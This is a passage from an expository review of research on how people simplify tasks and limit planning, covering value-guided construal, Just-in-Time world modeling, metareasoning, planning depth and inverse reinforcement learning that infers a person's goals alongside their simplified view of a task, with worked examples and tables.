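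The experiments used mazes made of notched blocks. In the early mazes the notches were of little use, and people simplified by treating each block as solid. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people kept treating the blocks as solid when they would have done better to consider the notches. Ho compares this to walking around a building without considering the corridors inside it, which is usually sensible because few people walk to work through other people's homes. The woman at the wall could have made the same mistake if she had learned from earlier walls that openings lead nowhere.

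Two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, found that a model with both costs explained when people took good or bad routes and how long they took to respond. The response times matter because, if routes were the only evidence, the "switching cost" could simply be habit.

The effort of switching to a new view of a task justifies keeping the old one only when that effort exceeds what switching would save. The gap in the wall saves the woman eight steps on each trip to the café. Suppose that keeping the gap in mind takes effort equal to one step per trip, and that she must also make a one-time effort equal to ten steps to stop seeing the wall as solid. For a single trip, switching takes effort equal to 11 steps and saves eight, so she should go round. For two trips, it takes 12 and saves 16, so she should use the gap. If she expects to go to the café every week, the calculation favours the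 long way only if she considers each trip separately. She may also not know that there is anything to gain, since she would have to think about the gap to find out.

### Where attention falls

Attention also tends to take in neighbouring obstacles together, even when the task doesn't require it. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira et al., 2025) reanalysed the first two maze experiments and added a new one, run in person. In the new experiment, 35 people each studied mazes for six seconds at a time, looking at the centre while a camera tracked their eyes. In all three datasets, people who reported noticing an obstacle also tended to report noticing its nearest neighbours, and tended not to report the obstacles furthest away, even after the researchers accounted for the obstacles' relevance. An irrelevant obstacle can evidently enter a construal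 because it stands next to a relevant one.

When most of the relevant obstacles were on the left or right side of the maze, people's reports were closer to the predictions of value-guided construal, and people moved faster and stayed closer to the best route. There was no similar consistent effect when most of the obstacles were in the top or bottom half.

The researchers then modelled attention as a spotlight, replacing each obstacle's predicted probability with an average over the obstacles within three squares. In the two-obstacle maze, if B stood that close to A, a simple average of 95% and 27% would give both of them 61%. The spotlight model fitted all three datasets better than the original, by between 71 and 203 points of BIC. BIC is a measure similar to AIC, and a difference of ten is usually considered very strong evidence. But in the new experiment, the improvement came entirely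 from mazes whose relevant obstacles were spread over both sides. In the other mazes, the original model fitted better by 42 points.

People also differed in stable ways. Some favoured one side of a maze whether or not the relevant obstacles were there, and the strength of this preference on one type of maze correlated at 0.88 with its strength on the other. These limits are structured, and nothing suggests that they help with the task. Banerjee and colleagues extend value-guided construal with a related bias, a standing tendency to notice or ignore certain types of object.

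Another result is hard to reconcile with the claim of optimal allocation. If the theory's construals were the best ones to plan with, people should do worse when they depart from them, but they solved mazes faster on trials where their reports departed further from the theory's predictions. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other factors, including the left-right effect, influence both construals and speed. Participants also solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with little deviation from the best path, so there were few failures to explain.

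### Does choosing what to ignore mean solving the task first?

A planner who followed the theory literally would have to evaluate every construal before choosing one. To decide whether to leave out A, she would have to work out how well a plan made without A would perform in a maze that contains it. With seven obstacles she would have 128 construals to compare, and with 20 she would have more than a million. One of the 128 is the complete maze, so she would solve the full problem, and 127 others, while searching for a simpler one. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, conclude that finding the best construal this way takes more computation than including every object.

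Ho and colleagues made all these comparisons on a computer to find out what an ideal planner would attend to. They state that the procedure is not a model of what happens in people's heads, and they leave open how people find good construals. Their theory is a standard for judging construals, and people can come close to that standard without calculating it, just as a golfer can have a nearly ideal swing without solving any equations.

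For this reply to work, people need a method that takes less thought and usually gives a similar answer. They could rely on habit and reuse their last construal, but Ho and colleagues' participants picked out the relevant obstacles even though the arrangement was new in every maze. They could also use simple visual cues, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that spatial attention acts as an early filter on what people consider. One of the ten rival predictors was close to such a cue. It measured how far an obstacle overlapped with the paths someone would take if the maze were empty. On the mazes with distant but relevant obstacles, it added almost nothing to the prediction of recall, but it was the second most important predictor of which hidden obstacles people chose to reveal.

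Chen and colleagues turn a similar idea into a full procedure, the Just-in-Time model, which builds the construal during planning:

1. Start with only the player, the goal and the central cross, which is the same in every maze.
2. Plan a route through this nearly empty maze, using a search algorithm with some randomness.
3. Follow the route in imagination, checking each next square against the maze on the screen.
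4. If an object is in the way, add it to the construal and plan a new route from that point.
5. Let objects fade from memory as the time since they were added grows.

In the two-obstacle maze, the first route the planner imagines runs into A. She adds A to her construal and finds a way around it, and she adds B only if the new route also runs into B. She ends up with the best of the four construals without comparing any of them.

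Chen and colleagues compared the Just-in-Time model with the best-fitting version of value-guided construal on the original maze data. The two were nearly tied on recall, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with people's answers. In the experiments with hidden obstacles, the Just-in-Time model did much better, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 on one set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 on the other. However, hidden obstacles give it an advantage, because nobody can choose in advance among obstacles they haven't seen.

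A fairer comparison needs a fully visible scene in which the two models disagree. Chen and colleagues built such scenes from a game in which a ball drops through an array of bumpers and people predict which of five buckets it will land in. The ball was almost sure to hit some bumpers, but they didn't affect which bucket it landed in. Others had a large effect, but the ball hit them only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the bumpers that affect the result, and the Just-in-Time model predicts better memory for the ones hit more often. People better remembered the bumpers hit more often. With settings carried over from an earlier experiment, the Just-in-Time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and value-guided construal's predictions correlated at −0.65.

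The result suggests that people represent whatever they run into while simulating, and that in most mazes these happen to be the objects that matter. It doesn't refute value-guided construal for mazes, because predicting where a ball will land is a different task from planning a route. The two accounts can also make different predictions about a maze. If two routes look equally good and a distant obstacle blocks one of them, the value-guided planner always represents that obstacle, while the Just-in-Time planner represents it only if she happens to try the blocked route first.

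So the regress is answered, since people can arrive at good construals without comparing them. "Optimal" now describes the procedure that builds the construal, not the construal itself, as in Lieder and Griffiths's definition. Chen and colleagues tested their procedure, the Just-in-Time model, on 40 randomly generated mazes. They scored each method by the length of its route, the computation it used and the number of objects it represented. The Just-in-Time model scored best under most assumptions about the penalties for computation and representation. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for representation. Including every object scored best when the penalty was large for computation and small for representation. The only other method tested was a construal chosen at random, so the comparison doesn't show that no better procedure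 exists.

Chen and colleagues' scenes were also simple. Nothing moved until the ball dropped, everything stayed in view during planning, and only a handful of objects mattered. The researchers expect people in familiar places to rely partly on construals they have already learned, such as a set of landmarks in their home town.

The procedure also corrects only the omission of obstacles. A planner notices a missing obstacle when her imagined route runs into it. But if she leaves out an opening, her imagined route goes round the wall and meets nothing unexpected, so even checking every step gives her no reason to look at the gap. She would miss the notches in the same way once she had learned to treat the blocks as solid, even if switching took no effort.

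## How far ahead does a planner look when thinking is costly?

A planner who has settled on a construal still has to decide how long to think about it. The woman at the wall may have noticed the gap and set off before working out where it leads. At each point she can trace the path a little further in her head or act on what she has worked out so far.

### The value of one more look

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea for computer programs in a 1991 article on metareasoning, which means reasoning about how to reason. They treated a computation as an action with a price. Its value is the improvement that the agent can expect in her choice, minus the cost of the computation:

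$$\text{VOC}(c \mid b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b']\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what she will believe after computation c, and U(a) is the total reward that follows from action a. The first term is the reward she can expect from her best action after thinking, averaged over what she might find out. The second is the reward she can expect from her best action if she acts now.

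Suppose an agent estimates that option one is worth 5 and option two is worth 4. Looking once more would show her that option two is really worth either 7 or 1, with equal chance. She would switch to option two if it were worth 7 and otherwise take option one for 5, so looking would get her 6 on average, which is 1 more than acting now. She should therefore look if the effort reduces her payoff by less than 1. If it would reduce her payoff by more, she takes option one without looking, even when option two is really worth 7.

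An observer who knows all these numbers, including what option two is really worth, can learn about her cost from her choice:

| What she does | Option two is really worth 7 | Option two is really worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes option two | She looked, so a look costs her less than 1 | Never happens |
| Takes option one | She didn't look, so a look costs her more than 1 | No evidence, since she takes option one either way |

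If the observer doesn't know what option two is worth, seeing her take option one is only weak evidence about how much a look costs her. If he starts with a probability of one half that it costs her less than 1, he lowers that to one third. He learns more if he can see whether she looks, for instance by tracking her eyes. A pause before she chooses would also be a clue.

A look has value only if it could change her choice. If it would show option two to be worth 5 or 3, she can't do better than 5, so she shouldn't look, however little looking costs. If every value in the original example doubles, looking gains her 2 instead of 1. An agent whose looks cost 1.5 would skip the look at the original stakes and take it at the doubled ones, and an observer who saw both decisions would know that her cost lies between 1 and 2. An agent with a fixed habit of never examining second options would skip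 the look both times.

### Planning a sequence of thoughts

The formula assumes that the agent acts straight after the look, which can make her stop too early. Suppose her estimate of 4 for option two is the sum of two hidden parts, each equally likely to be worth 3 or 1, and looking at either part costs 0.1. One look can't improve her choice, because even finding a 3 only raises her estimate of option two to 5, level with option one. The formula therefore gives the first look a value of −0.1. But if she finds a 3, a second look would show whether option two is worth 6 or 4, and choosing with that knowledge gains her 0.5 on average. Counting this later benefit, the first look is worth 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.1, so she should take it.

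In 2012, Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues captured such benefits by treating thinking as a Markov decision process of its own, the meta-level decision process, whose states are the agent's beliefs. Bellman's equation then compares stopping with the best next computation:

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b],\;\; \max_c \Big[-\text{cost}(c) + \sum_{b'} P(b' \mid b, c)\,V(b')\Big]\Big\}$$

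An optimal policy for this process specifies what to think about next and when to stop, rather than setting a fixed planning depth. The agent may look far down one branch and hardly consider another, depending on what she has found so far.

### Watching people plan

Actions alone reveal little about how a person plans. In the Mouselab task, players can uncover hidden rewards before choosing a path. In one version, a cartoon spider makes three moves through a web of circles, each hiding a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking a circle reveals its value and brings a three-second wait. There are only eight routes, but more than 2.7 billion possible orders in which to inspect the web before choosing one. The clicks show which future states a person inspects and when the person stops.

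The researchers calculated the optimal meta-level policy for this game and compared it with 48 combinations of simpler heuristics. In the first experiment, 95 people earned 4.9 points more per round than random clicking would have, and 0.9 points less than the best possible result for the same number of clicks. They clicked on the most promising route 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and between 75% and 100% for the optimal policy, depending on the cost of a click. The optimal policy gave the best predictions for 45 people, and best-first search, which always extends the route that looks best so far, gave the best predictions for another 41.

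Best-first search is close to optimal in that web, so the result can't separate people who allocate thought well from people who always use this one heuristic. The second experiment, with 298 people, put all the large gains and losses at the first step of a route in one version, at the last step in another, and anywhere in a third. The best order of search was different in each version, and people's clicks changed accordingly. In a third experiment, 291 people could click on any circle from the start. When the large rewards were at the end of the web, people most often began there and worked backwards. A fourth experiment replaced the web with a road trip and hidden hotel prices. In seven of eight versions of the task, the optimal policy predicted people's clicks better than any combination of heuristics.

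People also departed from the optimal policy in regular ways. They preferred to think in the order of travel. When rewards were equally large throughout the web, 92.4% of their clicks were on circles next to the start or directly beyond one they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. This habit lost them very little. They also differed in when they stopped. The optimal policy stops mainly when the best route is well ahead of the second best, and people responded to that lead only about a third as strongly.

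These experiments test how well people direct their thinking more than how much they think. The researchers estimated each person's cost per click from that person's own clicks, so they inferred a high cost for anyone who clicked rarely. The screen also kept all revealed numbers in view, so people didn't have to remember them.

*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) tests how much people think. Each click deducts points, and the experiment combines a high or low deduction with a wide or narrow range of rewards. Someone who allocates thinking well should click most when the deduction is low and the rewards vary widely. The researchers set out to show that people learn this adjustment gradually. If they do, an observer can't infer how burdensome someone finds deliberation from their first few decisions in an unfamiliar task, because that person hasn't yet learned how much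 thinking helps.

### Stopping at a loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence against good allocation of thinking. In the experiment, 46 people planned sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes, where each move won or lost points. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140. A route that loses 70 and then gains 140 is worth 70 overall, but a person who stops thinking at the loss will value it at −70.

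A model in which people evaluated every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model predicted 91%. In that model, people had one probability of cutting off their search after a large loss and another after any other move, and they could also be drawn to boxes that had usually brought high rewards. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss. People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this didn't explain why they were more likely to stop after large losses.

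Cutting off a branch in this way is called pruning, and it can be a good use of limited thought. It lost people nothing in the group with losses of 140, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. It lost people the most points in the group with losses of 70. Yet Huys and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how readily people pruned. People took the stretch through the 70-point loss and collected the gain behind it when that stretch was the whole problem, but they tended to avoid it when it came at the end of a longer sequence. The researchers concluded that pruning is a reflex that large losses trigger whether or not it helps.

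If large losses usually signal a bad branch, then stopping at them may be the best available procedure over a lifetime of decisions. Lieder and Griffiths's definition of resource rationality allows this defence, since it ranks procedures by their average results. But almost any fixed habit would suit some environment, so the defence is weak unless somebody measures how often large gains follow large losses in everyday life. The groups also had only 15 or 16 people each, so the study could have missed a modest difference in pruning.

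### Time pressure

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested what people do at the point where they stop planning. They proposed that people work out the first k steps explicitly and then fill in the rest from habit, using a remembered estimate of how well things usually go from there:

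$$Q(s_0,a_0) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^{k}\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s_k,a_k)$$

With k = 0 the choice is pure habit, and with a large enough k it is pure planning.

In their task, two choices led to one of four end points, only one of which held a reward at any time. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time and an unusual one otherwise. Suppose a player gets the usual result from her first choice and the unusual one from her second, and finds the reward. If she plans both steps, she will change her first choice next time, because the other one is more likely to lead back to that end point. If she plans one step and relies on habit after that, she will repeat her first choice, because it took her to a place from which she reached the reward.

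Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed the two strategies, but the group with less time relied more on the shallower one. Keramati and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a tradeoff between speed and accuracy sets the depth of planning. The result clearly supports a structured limit. It is weaker evidence that people choose their depth well, because anyone who thinks at a fixed speed will plan less far ahead in 0.7 seconds than in two.

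### Practice

Board games leave more room for deep planning. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a two-player game where each player tries to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a model that searches ahead from the current position, extends the most promising line of play, prunes poor moves and sometimes overlooks part of the board. Planning depth is the length of the best line the model has found when it stops searching.

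Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they made fewer oversights. Their playing strength improved by 90 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess), of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. In a separate experiment, 30 people planned about 0.6 of a move deeper with 20 seconds per move than with five, but they played no better. In the model, this is because they also made more oversights when they had more time.

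The estimates of absolute depth are less certain than these changes. The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. It stops searching at random, so it often keeps searching after its decision is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimated depth fell. The size of the drop depends on a threshold they couldn't determine from people's choices, but practice increased the estimated depth under every threshold they tried. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that one player plans deeper than another without knowing how deep either plans.

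Those estimates come from people who had played for hours. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* has since taken its expert model, which searches about five moves deep, from *Expertise increases planning depth*. The later paper's own account of people new to a game involves much shallower thinking, as its title indicates.

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that an experienced agent will search less, because her habitual estimates have become accurate and further thought is unlikely to change her choice. In the example with two options, she would already know roughly what option two is worth, so examining it would gain her little. This prediction is compatible with the finding that experienced four-in-a-row players plan further ahead, because the game has about 10¹⁶ possible positions and players can't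 rely on remembering how each one turned out. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise the important features faster, which lets them evaluate more positions in the same time. Practice can thus reduce both the effort a computation takes and its benefit, and an observer who knows only that somebody is experienced can't tell which effect is larger.

### Matching depth to the problem

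In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) varied the problem but kept the time limit fixed. People had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid on their phones, and earned more points for finishing sooner. The path had to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some of the 90 problems, but in others it led to a dead end, and the player had to think up to eight gems ahead.

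The researchers simulated eight planners that looked one to eight gems ahead and compared them with the paths of 65 people, up to the first time each person backtracked. For each group of problems, people's behaviour best matched the shallowest planner that could solve them. This is partly because a planner that looks too few gems ahead can't solve the problem, so anyone who does solve it will resemble a deeper planner, whatever method they used. It is more informative that people resembled the shallow planners when shallow planning was enough.

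This looks like good allocation, but it raises the same regress as choosing a construal. A player can't know that a problem requires planning five gems ahead until she finds that four aren't enough. She could start with a short plan and extend it whenever she sees a dead end coming, reaching the right depth without choosing it in advance. Eluchans and colleagues compared planners with fixed depths, so their analysis doesn't show how people arrive at the right one.

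### When the observer assumes optimal thinking

An observer who assumes that people think optimally will do reasonably well with someone who has practised a simple task and can see the results of each step, but worse with someone who prunes by reflex. Suppose option two in the earlier example begins with a large loss, and the demonstrator stops thinking there even though a look would cost her only 0.2. She takes option one, although option two was worth 7. The observer concludes that a look costs her more than 1, at least five times the true figure, and he will expect her to skip other looks that she would take. If he already knows from other decisions that a look costs her 0.2, he instead wrongly concludes that she did look and that option two is worth less than 5 to her.

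He can avoid both mistakes by treating the reflex as a separate limit and estimating from her behaviour how likely she is to stop after a loss. He then keeps the structure of her limits but no longer assumes that she allocates thought well. Some algorithms similarly estimate planning depth together with the rewards.

People seem to allow for each other's limited capacity to plan. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, participants predicted whether an agent would take a familiar route or a new short cut. They were more likely to expect the familiar route if the agent had taken it many times, was short of time or had something else to think about.

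### Limited depth and discounting

A person who passes up a large, distant reward may not have thought that far ahead, or may care less about rewards that come late. A limit on planning depth leaves late rewards out of the calculation unless the person estimates them from habit, whereas discounting includes them at a reduced value. In Keramati and colleagues' formula, the depth k and the discount factor γ are separate quantities.

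Suppose one planner looks exactly three steps ahead and doesn't discount, and another looks all the way ahead but halves a reward's value for each step of delay (γ = 0.5). Each must choose between 4 points at the first step and a larger reward later.

| Alternative to 4 points at the first step | Looks three steps ahead | Discounts by half per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points at the third step | Takes the 10 | Takes the 4, because the 10 is worth 2.5 to her |
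| 10 points at the fourth step | Takes the 4 | Takes the 4, because the 10 is worth 1.25 to her |
| 100 points at the fourth step | Takes the 4 | Takes the 100, because it is worth 12.5 to her |

An observer who sees only the choice with 10 points at the fourth step can't tell the two planners apart, but he can if he moves the reward one step closer or makes it much larger.

The difference is harder to detect when the depth varies at random. Suppose a planner has a 50% chance of stopping her search after each step and counts everything beyond that point as zero. She includes a reward at the fourth step one time in eight, so on average she values it at an eighth of its size, just as the discounter does. One of Huys and colleagues' models, which they named "Discount", has this form. But if this planner acts on a single search each time, she takes the 100 points about one time in eight, while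 the discounter takes them every time.

Telling the planner about the distant reward also distinguishes the explanations. A planner who looks three steps ahead takes the 10 points at the fourth step once she hears about them, but a discounter already knew about them and still prefers the 4 points.

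## How can an observer infer a goal when the agent may have simplified the task?

A pedestrian waiting to cross a busy road stands in the bicycle lane. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows what the lane is for would struggle to explain this, except by inferring that she wants a bicycle to hit her. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a method that jointly infers what a person wants and the simplified version of the task they used to plan.

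### Adding the construal to Bayes' rule

Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator planned with the true dynamics T, the rule for what each action leads to. The observer sees a trajectory ζ, which lists the states she passed through and the action she took in each, and infers her reward function R:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(R) \prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π with the subscripts R and T is the Boltzmann-rational policy of a planner who wants R and believes T. Rane and colleagues replace T with the construed dynamics T̃, the rule as the demonstrator pictures it, and infer both unknowns:

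$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde{T}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

An observer who only wants to know the reward then adds up the results over all the construals:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \sum_{\tilde{T}} P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta)$$

The first formula is a special case of the other two, in which the observer is certain that the demonstrator saw the task as it is. The computation has four steps:

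1. List the rewards the demonstrator might have and the construals she might be using, and give each pair a prior probability.
2. For each pair, work out how she would plan if the construal were accurate.
3. Multiply together the probabilities that this plan gives to the actions she actually took.
4. Multiply by the prior, rescale so that all the pairs add up to one, and sum the pairs that share a reward.

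### Three mazes

Suppose an observer watches a demonstrator in three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. In mazes one and three, pink is behind a wall and can be reached only through a gap. In maze two, both goals are in the open. At first, the observer thinks the demonstrator is equally likely to prefer either goal, and equally likely to notice the gaps in all three mazes or in none. In each maze, the demonstrator has a 0.95 probability of going to the goal she prefers among those she thinks she can reach. Otherwise she ends up at the other goal, even if she gets there by accident through a gap she didn't notice.

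She goes to yellow in maze one, pink in maze two and yellow in maze three. The table gives the score for these choices under each combination of preference and construal.

| Preference and construal | Yellow in maze one | Pink in maze two | Yellow in maze three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices gaps | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0024 |
| Prefers pink, misses gaps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8574 |
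| Prefers yellow, notices gaps | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0451 |
| Prefers yellow, misses gaps | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0451 |

All four combinations have the same prior, so the observer can compare the products directly. The two pink rows add up to 0.86 and the whole column to 0.95, so the probability that she prefers pink is 0.86/0.95, or 90.5%. A reward-only observer uses only the two rows in which she notices gaps, and gets a probability of 5%.

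Under joint inference, the probability that she prefers pink is 34.5% after the first maze, 90.9% after the second and 90.5% after the third. Under reward-only inference, it is 5%, then 50%, then 5%. Her first choice, yellow, is weak evidence for the joint observer because three of the four combinations predict it. Her choice of pink in the second maze is strong evidence because gaps make no difference there. It also makes him 91% sure that she misses gaps, which would explain why someone who prefers pink chose yellow in the first maze. He therefore expects her to choose yellow in the third. The reward-only observer gives each choice the same weight, so two yellow choices outweigh one pink.

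More mazes of the first kind wouldn't help the joint observer much. If she went to yellow in a hundred of them, he would still give pink a probability of one third, because the three combinations that predict yellow would remain equally likely. The reward-only observer would give pink a probability below 0.3% after two mazes.

Maze two alone would give a 95% probability that she prefers pink and even odds on whether she notices gaps, so the observer can learn her preference there without learning anything about her construal. This is a small problem for the claim in the paper's title, that an observer needs concept alignment before he can get a person's values right. Rane and colleagues use "concept alignment" to mean that he represents the situation the same way she does. He still needs her construal to interpret the other two mazes, or to predict where she will go in a fourth maze with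 a gap.

The example so far uses only the goal she reaches, but the formula scores every step, so her route can matter a great deal. Suppose maze two also has a gap that shortens the way to pink. Someone who notices gaps goes through it with probability 0.95, and someone who misses them walks round with the same probability. If she walks round, the final probability that she prefers pink rises from 90.5% to 94.8%. If she goes through the gap, it falls to 50%, because it is then less plausible that the two yellows came from overlooking the way to pink.

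### Simulated demonstrators and human observers

Rane and colleagues tested the method on three mazes built from the notched blocks that earlier experiments had used to study rigid construals. A demonstrator who understands notches can walk through them, while one who doesn't treats each block as solid. The pink goal could be reached without notches in one maze, but only through notches in the other two. The researchers simulated four demonstrators, one for each combination of preference and construal, walking through all three mazes. They then ran both kinds of inference on the twelve paths.

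The two methods did equally well when the demonstrator understood notches. Their results differed for the demonstrator who preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and who therefore reached pink in only one of the three mazes. Joint inference correctly identified her preference for pink, while reward-only inference gave yellow with high confidence. The paper also cites a bound on how much harm such a mistake can do, which grows with the difference between the true and the construed dynamics.

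The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people. For each demonstrator, participants answered true or false on whether the person realised that they could walk through notches and whether the person preferred pink to yellow. The table gives the share who got the preference right.

| Demonstrator | Participants who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
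| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

In the hard case, most people didn't just count visits, which would have pointed to yellow. Joint inference had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average judgements of preference, compared with 0.76 for reward-only inference.

Each of those correlations rests on four points, one per demonstrator. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to almost 1 for the first and from −0.75 to 0.99 for the second. An observer who answered pink, pink, yellow, yellow with certainty would correlate at 0.97 with people's averages in the table. Changing the second answer to yellow would lower the correlation to 0.76, so one answer about one demonstrator could account for the whole gap. The study is good evidence that joint inference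 gets the hard case right where reward-only inference gets it wrong. It provides little evidence about whether people weigh the possibilities as the formula does, and the 70–30 split on the hard case suggests that many of them found it difficult or ignored construals.

Participants may also have used a simpler method. They could get all four preferences right by looking only at the maze with both goals in the open and ignoring the other two mazes. The instructions made it easy to see why that maze matters. They stated that notches can be hard to see, that a person might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone picks their preferred goal if they think they can get to it. These are the main assumptions of the joint model, so the experiment tests whether participants could apply them after being told, whereas an observer in ordinary life has to realize without being told that someone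 may have missed a notch.

### Where the list of construals comes from

Rane and colleagues wrote the two construals into the model by hand. They knew which feature people might overlook because they had designed the mazes around it. They say that a hard-coded model would clearly be insufficient in the real world. Their formula does not derive the construals from how much effort thinking takes. They also did not vary how much the notches mattered to see whether demonstrators attended to them more. Their demonstrator who misses notches does so even when this loses her the preferred goal, which happens in two of the three mazes. The study therefore supports the claim that limits have structure and that an observer should model that structure, but it gives hardly any support to the claim that people allocate their attention well.

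An observer could do without a list and estimate the demonstrator's whole picture of how the world works. *Concept Alignment* has precedents for this in machine learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) fits the reward and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics together, because the expert's behaviour depends on both. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) first learns a user's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, then gives them to an IRL algorithm as part of its model of the user. With simulated users whose beliefs were severely wrong, this method recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations. The paper also cites earlier work on how hard it is to deduce a person's rationality and rewards at the same time.

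The list of construals makes the joint problem much smaller. An arbitrary transition rule for the five-by-five grid of the walk to the café needs a separate probability distribution over 25 squares for each of 100 combinations of square and action, or 2,400 free numbers. If the observer is unsure only whether the woman sees the gap, he has just two construals to consider. However, he can't discover a simplification he didn't list. The second step of the computation also requires a plan for every pair of construal and reward, which means 1,280 planning problems for a seven-obstacle maze with 128 construals and ten candidate rewards. Banerjee and colleagues avoid some of this work by training a single driving policy and hiding objects from it, so that they don't have to solve each construal from scratch.

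### Weighting construals by their value

The even odds on noticing gaps were also an assumption. Value-guided construal offers a way to replace them, because it predicts how likely a planner is to include a detail. The value of representation depends on what she wants, so the prior has to depend on it too:

$$P(R, c) = P(R)\,P(c \mid R), \qquad P(c \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\text{VOR}_R(c)/\alpha\big)$$

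This is Ho and colleagues' rule for choosing a construal c at temperature α, with the value of representation (VOR) calculated for an agent with reward R. Banerjee and colleagues use a prior of this kind with known rewards and leave joint inference to future work.

Suppose that in the three mazes, the demonstrator values reaching her preferred goal 3 points more than reaching the other, holding the gap in mind takes away 1 point, and the temperature is 1. For simplicity, the calculation ignores her random slips and the lengths of the routes. If she prefers pink, holding the gap in mind in maze one gains her 3 points and loses her 1, so she does it with probability 88%. If she prefers yellow, the gap is no use to her, so she holds it in mind with probability 27%, and doing so doesn't change where she goes.

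Under this theory, a planner can form a new construal in each maze, so the observer must also stop assuming that the planner notices gaps either in every maze or in none. The table shows the effect of each change.

| What the observer assumes about gaps | Prefers pink, after maze one | After maze two | After maze three |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always notices them (reward-only) | 5.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
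| Even odds, the same in all three mazes | 34.5% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Even odds, afresh in each maze | 34.5% | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| Weighted by value, noticing costs 1 point | 14.2% | 75.9% | 34.2% |
| Weighted by value, noticing costs 5 points | 47.0% | 94.4% | 93.7% |

Drawing a new construal each time lowers the final figure from 90.5% to 84.0%, because someone who prefers pink must now have missed the gap twice. Weighting by value has a much larger effect, and its direction depends on how many points are deducted for noticing the gap. If the deduction is 1 point, someone who wanted pink would usually have found the gap, so the observer favours yellow. If it is 5 points, finding the gap isn't worthwhile even for someone who wanted pink, so the observer learns almost nothing from the two yellows.

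The strength of her preference also matters. If the penalty for noticing stays at 1 point and her preferred goal is worth only 1 point more than the other, the benefit of noticing equals the penalty, and the final probability of pink is 84.0%, as with even odds. If the preferred goal is worth 6 points more, the probability is 6.2%, close to the reward-only answer. An observer who uses this prior will therefore accept that she may like pink a little, but not that she likes it a lot and overlooked the way there. That conclusion would be reasonable for someone who allocates attention well, but badly wrong for someone with a fixed blind spot for gaps, such as the demonstrators in Rane and colleagues' simulations.

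He can reduce the problem by treating the cost as another unknown. If he gives even odds to a cost of 1 or 5 points and keeps the original 3-point difference between the goals, his final probability of pink is 88.6%. After seeing the path, he also raises his probability for the higher cost from 50% to 91%. But he still assumes that she weighs costs against benefits, and he can't test that with three choices.

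Value may not be the right thing to weight by, because Chen and colleagues' Just-in-Time model was better at predicting which hidden obstacles people inspected. Under a prior based on that model, the chance that the demonstrator notices a gap would depend mainly on whether it lies along the routes she imagines, and less on how much she wants what is behind it. Until someone tests such priors on the same paths, an observer who knows nothing about the demonstrator's attention is probably safer using even odds than a value-weighted prior with a guessed cost.

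### Children, language models and robots as observers

From an early age, people reason about what others have taken in. *Six-Year-Olds Use an Intuitive Theory of Attention to Infer What Others See* (Zhang, Berke and Jara-Ettinger, 2025) reports three experiments with children. By age six, children expected that taking in more objects would require a longer look. They inferred that someone who looked for longer was more likely to have an accurate picture of what was there, and that someone who looked longer at an object was more likely to want it.

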